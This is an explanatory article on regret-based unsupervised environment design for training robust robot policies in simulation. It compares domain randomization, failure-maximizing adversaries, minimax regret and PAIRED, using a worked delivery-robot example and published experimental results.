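# Regret-based environment design for training robust and cautious robot policies

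## Training robots on automatically chosen scenarios

Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods in which an automatic process, rather than an engineer, picks the simulated scenarios used to train a robot or other artificial agent. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named and formally defined the problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The best-known ones pick scenarios by regret, which is roughly how far the agent's performance in a scenario fell short of the best possible.

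A robot that carries parcels down the corridors of an office building will usually find the floor dry and the door at the end open, but sometimes a cleaner leaves a wet patch or somebody parks a trolley in the doorway. The robot should drive at full speed on the dry floor, slow down or steer around the water, and stop or turn back at the blocked door. The engineer wants one controller to handle all of these situations, but she cannot list every combination in advance, such as a wet patch just past a blind corner when the robot is carrying a heavy parcel.

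She will almost certainly train it in simulation. Reinforcement learning explores by trying random actions, which Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, call dangerous on physical hardware. It also often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, and current robot training needs far more. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots, four of them for a billion control steps per run. At 0.02 seconds a step, that is about 230 days of non-stop walking.

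Simulators differ from the real world in ways that roboticists call the reality gap. Real gears have slack, real parts wear out and bend, and low-fidelity simulated cameras lack the noise of real ones. Engineers can tune a simulator to match a particular machine, but Tobin and colleagues describe that work as slow and error-prone, and the simulator still leaves out some physical effects. The robot therefore has to learn a policy that still works in a world slightly different from the one it practised in, and its success depends heavily on which simulated worlds it trains in.

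### Rewards, values and advantages

A *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next; in practice it is a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the start until success, failure or a time limit. After every step the simulator hands out a *reward*, a number the engineer has programmed. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later ones counting for less:

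r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Training changes the policy so that its expected return goes up. Nothing else enters the calculation. If the engineer pays 100 points for a delivered parcel and takes off 1 point per second, then a skid that costs two seconds costs two points, however alarming it looks to the people in the corridor.

Most training methods also learn a *value function*, V(s), which predicts the return still to come from a situation s if the robot carries on with its present policy. Suppose that halfway down the corridor the prediction is 60 points. If the robot then collects 75, things went 15 points better than predicted; if it collects 45, they went 15 points worse. That difference is an estimate of the *advantage*. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis on these methods, gives the exact definition:

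A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return when the robot takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

One does not have to wait for the end of the episode to notice a bad prediction. The one-step error, called the temporal-difference error, compares two successive predictions:

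δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the robot rounds the corner and sees the wet patch, and the predicted return drops from 60 to 45 within a second. Ignoring the discount, the error is −1 + 45 − 60 = −16. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual way to estimate the advantage, sums these errors from the present step onwards, weighting the error k steps ahead by (γλ)ᵏ. When λ is 0, only the first error counts, so the estimate depends on a value function that may be wrong. Setting λ to 1 compares the whole rest of the episode with the prediction, which removes that bias but adds a lot of chance variation.

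Ordinary training already computes these prediction errors, and large errors on a scenario are a sign that the predictions there are still inaccurate. Several methods for choosing scenarios therefore reuse the errors as a score.

### Levels and the underspecified environment

The delivery robot does not sense everything that affects it. Wet and dry linoleum can look nearly the same on camera, so the robot may not detect the difference until a wheel slips. The standard model for such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions, the observations, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, an observation function that gives what the robot senses in each state, a reward function, and the discount factor. Since a single observation may not identify the state, policies for these problems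 often have a memory of earlier steps.

A POMDP describes one fixed world. Dennis and colleagues extend it to a range of worlds by adding a set Θ of free parameters, and call the result an *underspecified* POMDP, or UPOMDP. The transition function takes a setting θ from that set as an extra input, so the same action in the same state can lead to a different next state when θ changes. For the delivery robot, θ might include the friction of each stretch of floor, the weight of the parcel and the state of the door. The developer supplies the simulator and the list of things that can vary, but doesn't have to specify how often each setting occurs.

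A *level* is one complete setting of θ, such as friction of 0.2 between metres four and six, an 8 kg parcel and an open door. The word comes from video games, and *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses it for any environment instance with its own configuration of layout, appearance or dynamics. The *level space* is the set of all levels that the parameters can express. The definition by Dennis and colleagues is slightly more general because it lets θ change at every time step, as in a series of shoves, whereas a maze or a stretch of terrain keeps one setting for the whole episode. In the standard form, the policy never receives θ as an input and has to infer what it can about the level from its observations.

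In Gilewicz and colleagues' level space for robots, each level is a list of eight numbers between 0 and 1, plus a random seed. The numbers set features of the ground, including a slope between −20° and +18°, stairs with steps between 8 cm down and 5 cm up, trenches up to 6 cm wide, bumps, and blocks. These ranges apply before scaling to each robot's size. The walking policy gets no picture of the terrain, although the value function gets a coarse height map during training.

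The eight numbers that define this space do not include friction, so an automatic process can build a staircase but not a wet patch, however well it chooses levels. Gilewicz and colleagues set the ranges of these numbers on one robot, the W01-TEK, so that levels drawn at random would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable. On full-difficulty levels, the best training method then solved 43% for that robot, 19% for the Unitree Go1, and at most 5.0% for each of the other three. A success rate of 5% could mean either that the remaining levels are impossible for that robot's body or that no policy has learned to solve them yet.

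### Random levels and hostile levels

Training still requires a way to choose θ for each episode. The simplest is *domain randomization*, which draws every level from a fixed distribution, typically uniform over the ranges, regardless of how well the robot is doing.

Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table using hundreds of thousands of crude rendered images, varying the textures, lighting, camera position and clutter in each one. The textures were not meant to look real. They hypothesized that with enough variety in training, the network would process real images as one more variation, and it located objects in real webcam images to within about 1.5 cm on average. This experiment tested perception rather than a policy for controlling movement, but they also point to earlier work in which a robot learned to pivot a tool in its gripper under randomized friction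 and delays, and the skill carried over to the real machine.

According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually start by building a simulator close to the real system and calibrating it. They then randomize its parameters around the calibrated values and train for the best average result over the randomized simulators.

Dennis and colleagues object that good average performance guarantees nothing on a particular difficult configuration, and that a fixed distribution cannot adapt to the learner's progress. Uniform sampling can also make dangerous cases rare. If the dangerous case for the delivery robot requires three independent parameters each to fall in a particular tenth of its range, it appears on average once in a thousand episodes. Structured layouts are even rarer. Blocks placed at random on a grid hardly ever line up into walls, and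 when Dennis and colleagues tested agents trained on such grids in two hard mazes drawn by a human, the agents solved 0% of the trials in both.

Well-tuned domain randomization usually beats PAIRED, the first regret-based method, according to *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, an overview by the research group Agents Lab. But the tuning requires an engineer who already knows roughly which levels matter.

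The opposite approach is to seek out scenarios in which the robot fails. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated walker trained on carpet to cope with ice. They considered it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ between training and use, so they treated all such differences as extra forces on the body and trained a second agent, the adversary, to apply them. At each step, the adversary's reward is the negative of the walker's. The walker learns for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary learns against a frozen walker, and the cycle repeats. In the terms above, the adversary chooses a new θ at every step.

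Adversarial training worked reasonably well in simulation. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, and on four simulated bodies the adversarially trained policies had a higher mean reward than the ordinary ones, even when tested without an adversary. Results for the best single policies were more mixed. The adversarially trained policy scored 5854 against the ordinary one's 5418 on a two-legged walker and 5444 against 5093 on a running robot, but there was practically no difference on a hopper and a swimmer. When they changed the friction between training and testing, the ordinary policies lost a lot of reward and the adversarially trained ones lost less.

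The difficulty is deciding how much power to give the adversary. Pinto and colleagues cap its force, and they acknowledge that an unreasonably strong adversary "can always prevent the protagonist [the robot in training] from achieving the task". Dennis and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated one-legged hopper. They trained it against an adversary that added torques to its joints, and over 300 rounds they raised the limit on those torques from a tenth of the hopper's own strength to all of it. Once the adversary had full strength, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

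A failure-maximizing adversary that controlled the door would block it every time the delivery robot came through. The robot would learn nothing about wet floors and little about doors, because when no action changes the outcome, training has no better action to reinforce. A carefully chosen cap on the adversary avoids this, but the engineer must again tune by hand.

### The teacher and the student

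Both approaches fit one scheme, which these methods share. The policy in training is the *student*, and the process that chooses its levels is the *teacher*. Training starts from a random policy and goes round a loop:

1. The teacher proposes a batch of levels.
2. The student plays episodes on them.
3. The learning algorithm updates the student from the rewards.
4. The teacher takes in how the student did and adjusts its next proposals.

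Dennis and colleagues define the teacher as a function from policies to distributions over settings of θ. Domain randomization is a teacher that returns the same distribution regardless of what the student can do, so it omits step 4. The adversary of Pinto and colleagues is a teacher that returns whatever hurts the current student's performance most. In the quadruped benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues, one round puts 32 copies of the robot on each of 256 levels, for a total of 8,192 robots. A round is one episode, which lasts six simulated seconds on most of the machines. A run on the W01-TEK lasts about 120 rounds, so the teacher has few chances to change which levels it chooses.

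Regret-based teachers choose levels where the student does badly but could have done well. PAIRED, from 2020, trains a level generator that earns reward when a second agent outscores the student on the generator's levels. Prioritized level replay, also from 2020, records the levels the student has already played and returns to those where the value function's predictions were furthest off. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small random edits to high-regret levels so that complex levels develop from simple ones.

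It is unclear whether these methods carry over to the hazards the delivery robot would face. Gilewicz and colleagues note that researchers have compared them mostly on mazes, grid worlds, a car-racing game and a two-dimensional walker, and they knew of no earlier benchmark that tested the whole family under one protocol on legged robots in three dimensions. Agents Lab doubts that a teacher without prior knowledge could effectively search the enormous parameter spaces of some robot simulators. Even if the methods do carry over, a robot that earns a high return on wet floors has not necessarily learned to slow down on them.

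Regret-based teachers may not always avoid unsolvable levels in practice. In theory, the level with the blocked door has zero regret because no policy could deliver the parcel, so the teacher would not favor it. But computing regret requires knowing the best achievable return on the level, which the engineer doesn't know, so every practical method uses an estimate instead.

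## Why the teacher maximizes regret and not failure

Regret separates a robot that failed because nothing could have worked from one that failed because it chose badly. Write U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ. Dennis and colleagues define the regret of π on θ as the gap between that return and the best return any policy could have earned on the same level:

Regret(π, θ) = max_π′ U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

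Regret is never negative, and it is zero when π does as well on a level as any policy could. The comparison policy π′ can differ from level to level, so the student is measured against the best policy for each level, even if no single policy could do that well on all of them.

Minimax regret takes each policy's largest regret over all levels and picks the policy for which that number is smallest:

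argmin_π max_θ Regret(π, θ)

Maximin, at which a failure-maximizing teacher aims, works on the raw returns instead:

argmax_π min_θ U(π, θ)

### Choosing without knowing the odds

An engineer who can list the possible levels but has no idea how often each will occur faces what decision theorists call a decision under ignorance. Dennis and colleagues match each way of choosing levels to a decision-theory rule for making such decisions.

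| How the teacher chooses levels | Decision rule | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Insufficient reason: treat all levels as equally likely and maximize the average return | Laplace |
| Failure-maximizing adversary | Maximin: maximize the worst return | Wald |
| Regret-maximizing teacher | Minimax regret: minimize the largest regret | Savage |

The match extends beyond these three rows. Dennis and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every sensible way of ranking policies under ignorance corresponds to some teacher. A ranking is sensible, roughly, if it never prefers policy A to policy B when A's best result on any level is below B's worst.

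The three rules can lead to different choices for the delivery robot. Suppose the robot must commit to one of three policies before it can tell whether it faces a dry floor, a wet patch or a blocked door. Each cell below gives the return, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Dry floor | Wet patch | Blocked door | Worst return | Largest regret | Average at 90/5/5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
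| Fast | 10 (0) | −20 (25) | −5 (5) | −20 | 25 | 7.75 |
| Slow | 7 (3) | 5 (0) | −5 (5) | −5 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Stop | 0 (10) | 0 (5) | 0 (0) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

On the wet patch, for example, driving slowly earns the best available return, which is 5. Driving fast earns −20, so its regret is 5 − (−20) = 25. Trying the blocked door also has some regret here, even though no policy can deliver the parcel, because it loses 5 points that stopping would have saved.

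Maximin selects stop because its worst return, 0, is higher than that of any other policy. The robot avoids trouble but never delivers a parcel. Minimax regret selects slow, whose largest regret is 5. If the engineer instead trains on realistic frequencies of 90% dry floors, 5% wet patches and 5% blocked doors, fast has the highest average return, 7.75. Fast gains 3 points over slow on each dry floor and loses 25 on each wet patch, so it has the higher average of the two whenever dry floors are more than about 8.3 times as common as wet patches.

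If the three situations had equal weight, slow would have the highest average, at 2.3 against −5 for fast and 0 for stop. But domain randomization weights each level equally, not each kind of situation. If the simulator can produce twenty corridors, eighteen dry, one wet and one with a blocked door, a uniform draw gives the 90/5/5 split, and fast has the highest average. The result depends on how many separate levels the engineer happened to make for dry floors. Maximin and minimax regret don't have this problem, because a second copy of a level changes neither the worst return nor the largest regret.

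When an adversary can make a task impossible, maximin can teach a robot either to do nothing or to fail immediately, depending on the penalty for waiting. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each. In the first, a robot decides whether to reach for a bowl that an adversary has hidden in one of three cabinets. One cabinet is locked, and a failed attempt loses points, so the robot never reaches for the bowl. The second is a gridworld called Lava World, in which an agent searches a small platform for a goal it cannot see. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Stepping into the surrounding lava ends the episode with a 15-point penalty, even if the goal is there. The failure-maximizing adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time, and the agent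 learned to jump in immediately to avoid losing points on further steps.

### What each rule assumes

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by their axioms, which are general properties one might want a rule to have. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate his results for maximin and minimax regret. Both rules rank all the options consistently, and their rankings don't depend on the names of the options and situations. Both rank one option above another if it is better in every situation. Listing the same situation twice doesn't change either ranking. The rules differ on two other axioms.

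One problem with maximin is that its choice can depend on rewards that the robot cannot influence. Suppose the engineer adds 10 points to every episode with a blocked door, no matter what the robot does. The returns in that column become 5, 5 and 10. Maximin now switches from stop to slow, whose worst return has risen to 5 while that of stop is still 0. The bonus doesn't change how the robot's options compare with each other, so the switch is hard to defend. Minimax regret doesn't switch, because the bonus also raises the best return on the level by 10 points and so cancels out.

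Every policy takes longer to drive through a long corridor than a short one, so long corridors lower every policy's return. A failure-maximizing teacher is therefore rewarded for picking long corridors even when the student already drives them perfectly, while a regret-maximizing teacher is not.

The other axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that adding an option not change the ranking of the existing ones. Maximin satisfies this axiom but minimax regret does not, which is the basis of the oldest serious objection to regret, discussed below.

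Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms determine a single rule only if the ranges of possible returns in different situations overlap. In the delivery table, a dry floor gives returns from 0 to 10 and a blocked door gives −5 to 0, so the ranges touch at 0 but don't overlap. If no other outcomes were possible, the axioms would not determine which rule to use. If the robot can also hit a wall on a dry floor and get a negative return, the ranges do overlap.

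### When minimax regret guarantees success

The main formal argument for regret-based teachers is Theorem 1 of Dennis and colleagues. Under the following conditions, minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and the worst success is better than the best failure.
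- The gap between the two classes, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread among successes, S_max − S_min, and larger than the spread among failures, F_max − F_min.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where any policy can.

The policy from the last condition has a largest regret below the gap, C. On a solvable level, this policy and the best possible one both succeed, and on an unsolvable level both fail, so in either case their returns differ by less than C. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot minimize the largest regret.

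Neither maximin nor averaging has this property. In one of the paper's examples, policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin picks A, although only B ever succeeds. The example against averaging has five levels and counts any return of 75 or more as a success. A steady policy earns 75 on every level. Five risky policies each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, with a different bad level for each. However the levels are weighted, the steady policy averages 75 and the risky policies' averages have a mean of 80, so at least one risky policy beats the steady one. Minimax regret picks the steady policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each risky policy.

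The delivery robot's reward breaks the second condition. If a skid counts as a failed delivery, returns range from 5 to 10 for successes and from −20 to 0 for failures. The gap between the two classes is then 5, which is no larger than the spread among successes (5) or among failures (20). The last condition holds, since slow delivers on both levels where delivery is possible. Minimax regret still picks slow here, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that choice. If running into the blocked door did more damage, so that fast and slow both returned −12 there, the largest regret of slow would rise to 12 while that of stop stayed at 10. Minimax regret would then pick stop, even though slow would still succeed wherever success is possible.

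Any reward that deducts more points for worse damage is likely to cause this problem. If the deduction is 2 points for a scratch and 200 for a broken leg, the spread among failures is at least 198 points, and a successful delivery would have to be worth more than that. The first condition can also fail, because a robot that delivers the parcel after a hard collision may earn less than one that never set off. The returns then no longer separate successes from failures.

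The engineer can restore the theorem's conditions by raising the reward for deliveries. With 20 extra points per delivery, returns for successes range from 25 to 30, the gap is 25, and both spreads are smaller than the gap. Minimax regret then picks slow even when the return at the blocked door is −12, but it does so because a delivery is now worth enough to outweigh the damage from a failed attempt. The theorem is about completing the task whenever possible, and it doesn't separately limit the damage the robot does when it can't.

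### The game between teacher and student

No training method tries every policy on every level. Instead, the teacher and the student play a *zero-sum* game in which the teacher's score is the student's regret and the student's score is the negative of that regret. The best achievable return on a given level does not depend on what the student does, so raising the student's return on that level lowers its regret by the same amount. The student can therefore be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

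In the delivery table, this game goes round in circles if each side always plays its single best reply:

1. Against a slow student, the teacher blocks the door, where the regret is 5.
2. On blocked doors the best policy is to stop, so the student learns to stop.
3. Against a student that stops, the teacher offers a dry floor, where the regret is 10.
4. The student learns to drive fast, and the teacher answers with a wet patch, where the regret is 25.
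5. The student learns to slow down, and the cycle starts again.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Here one exists only if both sides can choose at random among their options. The student drives fast in 12.1% of episodes, drives slowly in 68.2% and stops in 19.7%. The teacher offers dry floors 37.9% of the time, wet patches 4.5% and blocked doors 57.6%. The student's expected regret is then about 4.0 on every level, slightly below the 5 it could guarantee with one fixed policy. A small share of wet patches is enough because the penalty for driving over one fast is so large. The share of blocked doors is high because the robot cannot see which level it is in.

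At an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the student's strategy also minimizes its worst case. Dennis and colleagues use this in Theorem 2 to show that a student in equilibrium with their teacher plays a minimax regret policy. In their method, a second agent estimates what was achievable, and the theorem also requires the teacher and that agent to coordinate perfectly against the student. They acknowledge that training several learners against each other may not converge. In the cycle above, an engineer who stopped training at the wrong moment would end up with a robot that drives fast.

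Even a perfect equilibrium limits regret only within the level space the engineer supplied. Lanier and colleagues argue that, in adversarial training generally, the worst-case guarantee extends only to variations the adversary can produce. Gilewicz and colleagues' terrains have no friction parameter, so an equilibrium over them would put no limit on a robot's regret on ice.

Agents Lab raises a more troubling objection: real training visits only finitely many levels. A student that recognizes each training level and has memorized the best behavior for it has zero regret on all of them, so it is a minimax regret policy over the training set. It can still be useless anywhere else. In its example, an agent sees only the tiles next to it and must reach a goal quickly. Following the blue tiles leads to the goal in every training level and in a level the agent has never seen, but in one training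 level the black tiles are a shortcut. A memorizing agent recognizes that level by its first view and takes the shortcut. It then makes the same turn in the unseen level, which starts with the same view, and goes the wrong way. An agent that always follows blue tiles would have reached the goal there, but it has positive regret in training because it misses the shortcut, so it is not a minimax regret policy over the training set.

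How much this matters depends on how many levels the student sees and how often it sees them. Memorizing is easy with three mazes and much harder with a huge supply of new ones, although Agents Lab notes that even simple games can take more than 10,000 training levels before the gap between training and test performance closes. At a minimum, the equilibrium argument can't explain good performance on new levels.

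### The reward scale

Minimax regret compares shortfalls on different levels, so the number of points the engineer attaches to each shortfall matters. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't affect the choice of policy, but changing a single penalty can. If a skid brought the fast policy's return on the wet patch to 0 instead of −20, its regret there would be 5, and its largest regret would tie with that of slow. The preference for slowing down on wet floors therefore came entirely from the size of the skid penalty. A tiny difference in return can also change the choice. Minimax regret selects slow if the return at the blocked door is −9.9, and stop if it is −10.1.

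The usual reply is that the alternatives also need comparisons across levels, since an average adds up returns from different levels and maximin compares them directly. Minimax regret ignores bonuses and penalties that the robot can't affect, so the engineer has fewer numbers to get right. This is a fair defence of regret against the alternatives, but an engineer who wants a cautious robot still has to decide how heavily to penalize a skid.

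### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose the delivery robot gets a fourth policy, which is to leave every parcel at reception. This earns 6 when the door is blocked. When the door is open, it earns −5, because somebody has to fetch a parcel that the robot could have delivered. The best return on the blocked-door level is now 6 instead of 0, so the regret of slow there rises from 5 to 11. The largest regrets become 25 for fast, 11 for slow, 10 for stop and 15 for reception. The minimax-regret choice switches from slow to stop, although the only change was adding a policy that is not chosen.

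Adding an option that minimax regret would never choose can also make its choice less cautious. A reckless sprint that earned 40 on a dry floor and −100 on a wet one would have a largest regret of 105, so the rule would reject it. But the sprint would increase the regret of the other policies on dry floors. The largest regret would rise to 33 for slow and 30 for fast, so the rule would pick fast.

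The problem extends beyond these cases. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if a suitably designed option is added. The paper suggests that someone could manipulate a decision by adding an artificial alternative. This particular result does not apply to a variant of the rule based on median regret, because extreme values affect it less. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats the violation of independence as well known and adopts a weaker axiom instead.

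Under the weaker axiom, a new option may change the ranking only if it is strictly the best one in some situation. Reception meets this condition because nothing else earns 6 at a blocked door, and the sprint meets it on a dry floor. An option that is worse than an existing one in every situation has no effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which people come to prefer a product after seeing it next to an inferior version. Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the common axioms, this weaker axiom, and the one about outcomes nobody can influence.

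Another reply is that nobody can add alternatives at will for a robot, because its body, sensors and controller determine which policies are possible. If leaving the parcel at reception really does earn 6, then a robot that runs into the blocked door has fallen 11 points short of what it could have earned. That seems right to me as a description of regret, but it is awkward for engineers, because fitting a new gripper or a faster motor can change how the robot ought to behave even in situations where it never uses the new part.

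### The hardest solvable levels

Lanier and colleagues object that minimizing the largest regret does not guarantee good performance on the hardest solvable levels. On a very hard level, even the best policy may get a return only slightly higher than the student's, so the regret is small and the teacher is unlikely to choose that level. Their alternative keeps the failure-maximizing adversary but penalizes it heavily for any level on which no policy can reach a return of λ, a threshold set by the engineer.

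In Lava World, the regret-maximizing teacher placed most goals on solid ground, which was an improvement on the other two approaches. But the agent's worst return over the reachable goals was still lower than that of an agent trained with the fine. On three simulated bodies pushed by random forces, with three thresholds each, the regret-based teacher performed well in only some of the settings. These comparisons used a slow procedure designed to bring every method close to an equilibrium, so poor convergence is unlikely to explain the difference.

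The drawbacks of the fine are that the engineer has to choose λ and that the student learns nothing from levels below λ. With λ set to 1, the blocked door drops out of the delivery table and the robot drives slowly, with a worst return of 5 on the two remaining levels. It would still drive slowly if it lost 1,000 points for hitting the door, because it would never encounter a blocked door in training.

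## PAIRED: a second agent shows what was achievable

Calculating regret requires the best return any policy could earn on the level, which nobody knows. Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED) instead uses the return of a second learning agent that plays the same levels. Dennis and colleagues call the student the protagonist, the second agent the antagonist, and the teacher the adversary. If the antagonist delivers the parcel on a floor where the student skids, the student could have done better. If a blocked door stops both agents, their returns are about equal and the teacher gets almost no reward.

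### One round of training

The student, the antagonist and the teacher are separate neural networks that start out random. One round goes as follows:

1. The teacher builds a level.
2. The student and the antagonist each play several episodes on it.
3. The training program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
4. The teacher receives that estimate as its reward, and reinforcement learning updates all three networks.

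Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best episode made the teacher's reward less noisy. However, it also makes the regret estimate positive when two agents are equally good and their results vary by chance.

In the published algorithm, the antagonist's reward is also the regret estimate, and the student's reward is its negative. As with exact regret, this is equivalent to each agent maximizing its own return, and *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED in this simpler way. Dennis and colleagues tried both versions, and agents trained on their ordinary reward learned to solve more complex mazes, probably because the other agent's score adds noise that the learner can't observe or control.

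The levels should start easy and get harder without a preset schedule. In the maze task, an agent that reaches the goal at step M of a possible T receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T. If the limit is 250 steps and the student still fails every maze, a maze that the antagonist solves in 25 steps has an estimated regret of 0.91, and a maze that it solves in 200 steps has an estimated regret of 0.28. The teacher therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the student cannot. Once the student solves that maze too, the teacher no longer gets a reward for it and has to find a harder one.

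### The maze and hopper experiments

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on small grids with 169 free tiles. The teacher saw the whole grid and placed the agent, the goal and then up to 50 blocks, one at a time. The agents saw only a five-by-five patch of tiles and the direction they were facing, so their networks had memory.

PAIRED was compared with three other teachers. The first placed everything at random. The second was a failure-maximizing teacher, which had no antagonist and was rewarded for low student returns. The third used populations of failure-maximizing teachers and students to approximate POET, an earlier method that evolves terrain for a two-dimensional walker. Only PAIRED's mazes kept developing longer solvable paths during training, and its students learned to solve more complex mazes than the other teachers' students did.

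They then tested students from PAIRED, random placement and the single failure-maximizing teacher on six kinds of maze, with ten trials for each of five training runs. All of them did well when only the number of blocks was unusual, though the failure-maximizing teacher's students were weaker on grids with 50 blocks. The differences grew on the mazes that a human had designed to be hard:

| Teacher | Labyrinth | Maze |
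|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Failure-maximizing | 10% | 0% |
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |

These success rates are modest, and the 18% is nine successes in 50 trials. Dennis and colleagues also chose some of their training settings using results from another labyrinth and another maze. But they searched the shared settings equally for all methods, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

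The other experiment used the one-legged hopper whose reward fell to zero against a full-strength failure-maximizing adversary. In the PAIRED version, the teacher applied the same torques to the student's hopper and the antagonist's. The student's reward fell as the torques grew, but the task remained solvable. Dennis and colleagues later changed the hopper's mass and the friction, neither of which had varied in training, and the PAIRED student earned more than the one trained by the failure-maximizing adversary. Because they measured total reward, we can't tell whether the hopper moved more carefully on slippery ground.

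### Why PAIRED trains badly

The antagonist is an ordinary learner and may not have found the best policy either. Suppose the student and the antagonist both drive fast on every floor. Both skid on the wet patch and earn −20, so the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is 25. If the teacher offers only dry floors, neither agent can improve by changing its policy, because driving fast is best there, and the teacher gains nothing by switching to a wet floor, because both agents would do equally badly on it.

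This is a Nash equilibrium, which is why the minimax-regret theorem also requires the teacher and the antagonist to coordinate. If the antagonist learned to slow down just as the teacher switched to wet floors, the two would gain 25 points. When the two don't coordinate, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that a student in equilibrium does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, so a robot can meet that standard and still skid on every wet floor if the antagonist skids too. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) likewise notes that PAIRED then minimizes regret only relative to the antagonist's policy.

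Training the teacher is also hard. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out that the teacher receives its reward only after it finishes building a level. In the maze task, it makes 52 placements and then gets a single number, with no indication of which blocks mattered. The agents also keep learning, so the same maze may produce a different reward a little later.

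Mediratta and colleagues found that the teacher's choices narrowed too early to a small range of designs. Its mazes became sparser and were often empty, so the student had little chance to learn to navigate around walls.

An unlucky start can prevent learning. Dennis and colleagues also tried a teacher that moved through all 169 tiles in order and could put a block on any of them. Its students could solve only mazes with paths about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 for the usual teacher's students. Their explanation is that a random teacher of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes. Both agents fail on those, so the regret estimate stays at zero and the teacher can't use it to learn how to build a solvable maze.

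The student can also fall behind the antagonist and never catch up. Mediratta and colleagues observed this in a car-racing game where the teacher draws each track by placing 12 control points. The first tracks happened to suit the antagonist. The teacher then drifted towards simple round tracks because the antagonist drove them well and the student did not. After five million steps, the student still could not drive them, even though both agents used the same learning algorithm and trained on the same tracks.

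In a sense the teacher was working as designed, since it offered easy levels that only the antagonist could solve. But the curriculum argument depends on the student learning from such levels, which didn't happen here.

### Encouraging variety and copying the other agent

Mediratta and colleagues tested three changes to PAIRED. The first gave the teacher and both agents an entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for keeping their choices varied.

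Another change lets the student copy the antagonist, which already succeeds on the levels where the student fails. They add a term to the student's training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + c × D(antagonist ‖ student)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the situations the student visits. The constant c sets how strongly the student imitates the antagonist. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the student.

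The racing tests used 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits and ten training runs per method. The maze tests used 12 mazes and five runs. The comparison methods in the last row are Robust PLR (a version of prioritized level replay) and ACCEL.

| Method | Racing, mean return | Trained with 25 blocks, mazes solved | Trained with 0–60 blocks, mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
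| + entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| + one-way copying | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| + two-way copying | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| + entropy bonus, one-way copying | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| + entropy bonus, two-way copying | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Comparison method | 531 (Robust PLR) | 64% (Robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus is the most dependable of these changes, improving PAIRED in all three settings and accounting for most of the gain in racing. Copying is much less predictable. Adding two-way copying to the bonus gives the best racing result, but on mazes built with 0–60 blocks the bonus works better alone.

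With 25 blocks, adding one-way copying to the bonus helps, but adding two-way copying hurts. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the antagonist doesn't need to copy the student there, because the two agents already perform about equally well. They also warn that copying can make a student less robust on unfamiliar levels when falling behind was not the problem. A delivery robot also cannot learn to slow down by copying an antagonist that drives fast.

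One weakness of the racing result is that the training settings were chosen using three of the 20 test tracks. Without those three, the best PAIRED variant still averages about 639 and Robust PLR about 525, so the lead doesn't depend on them.

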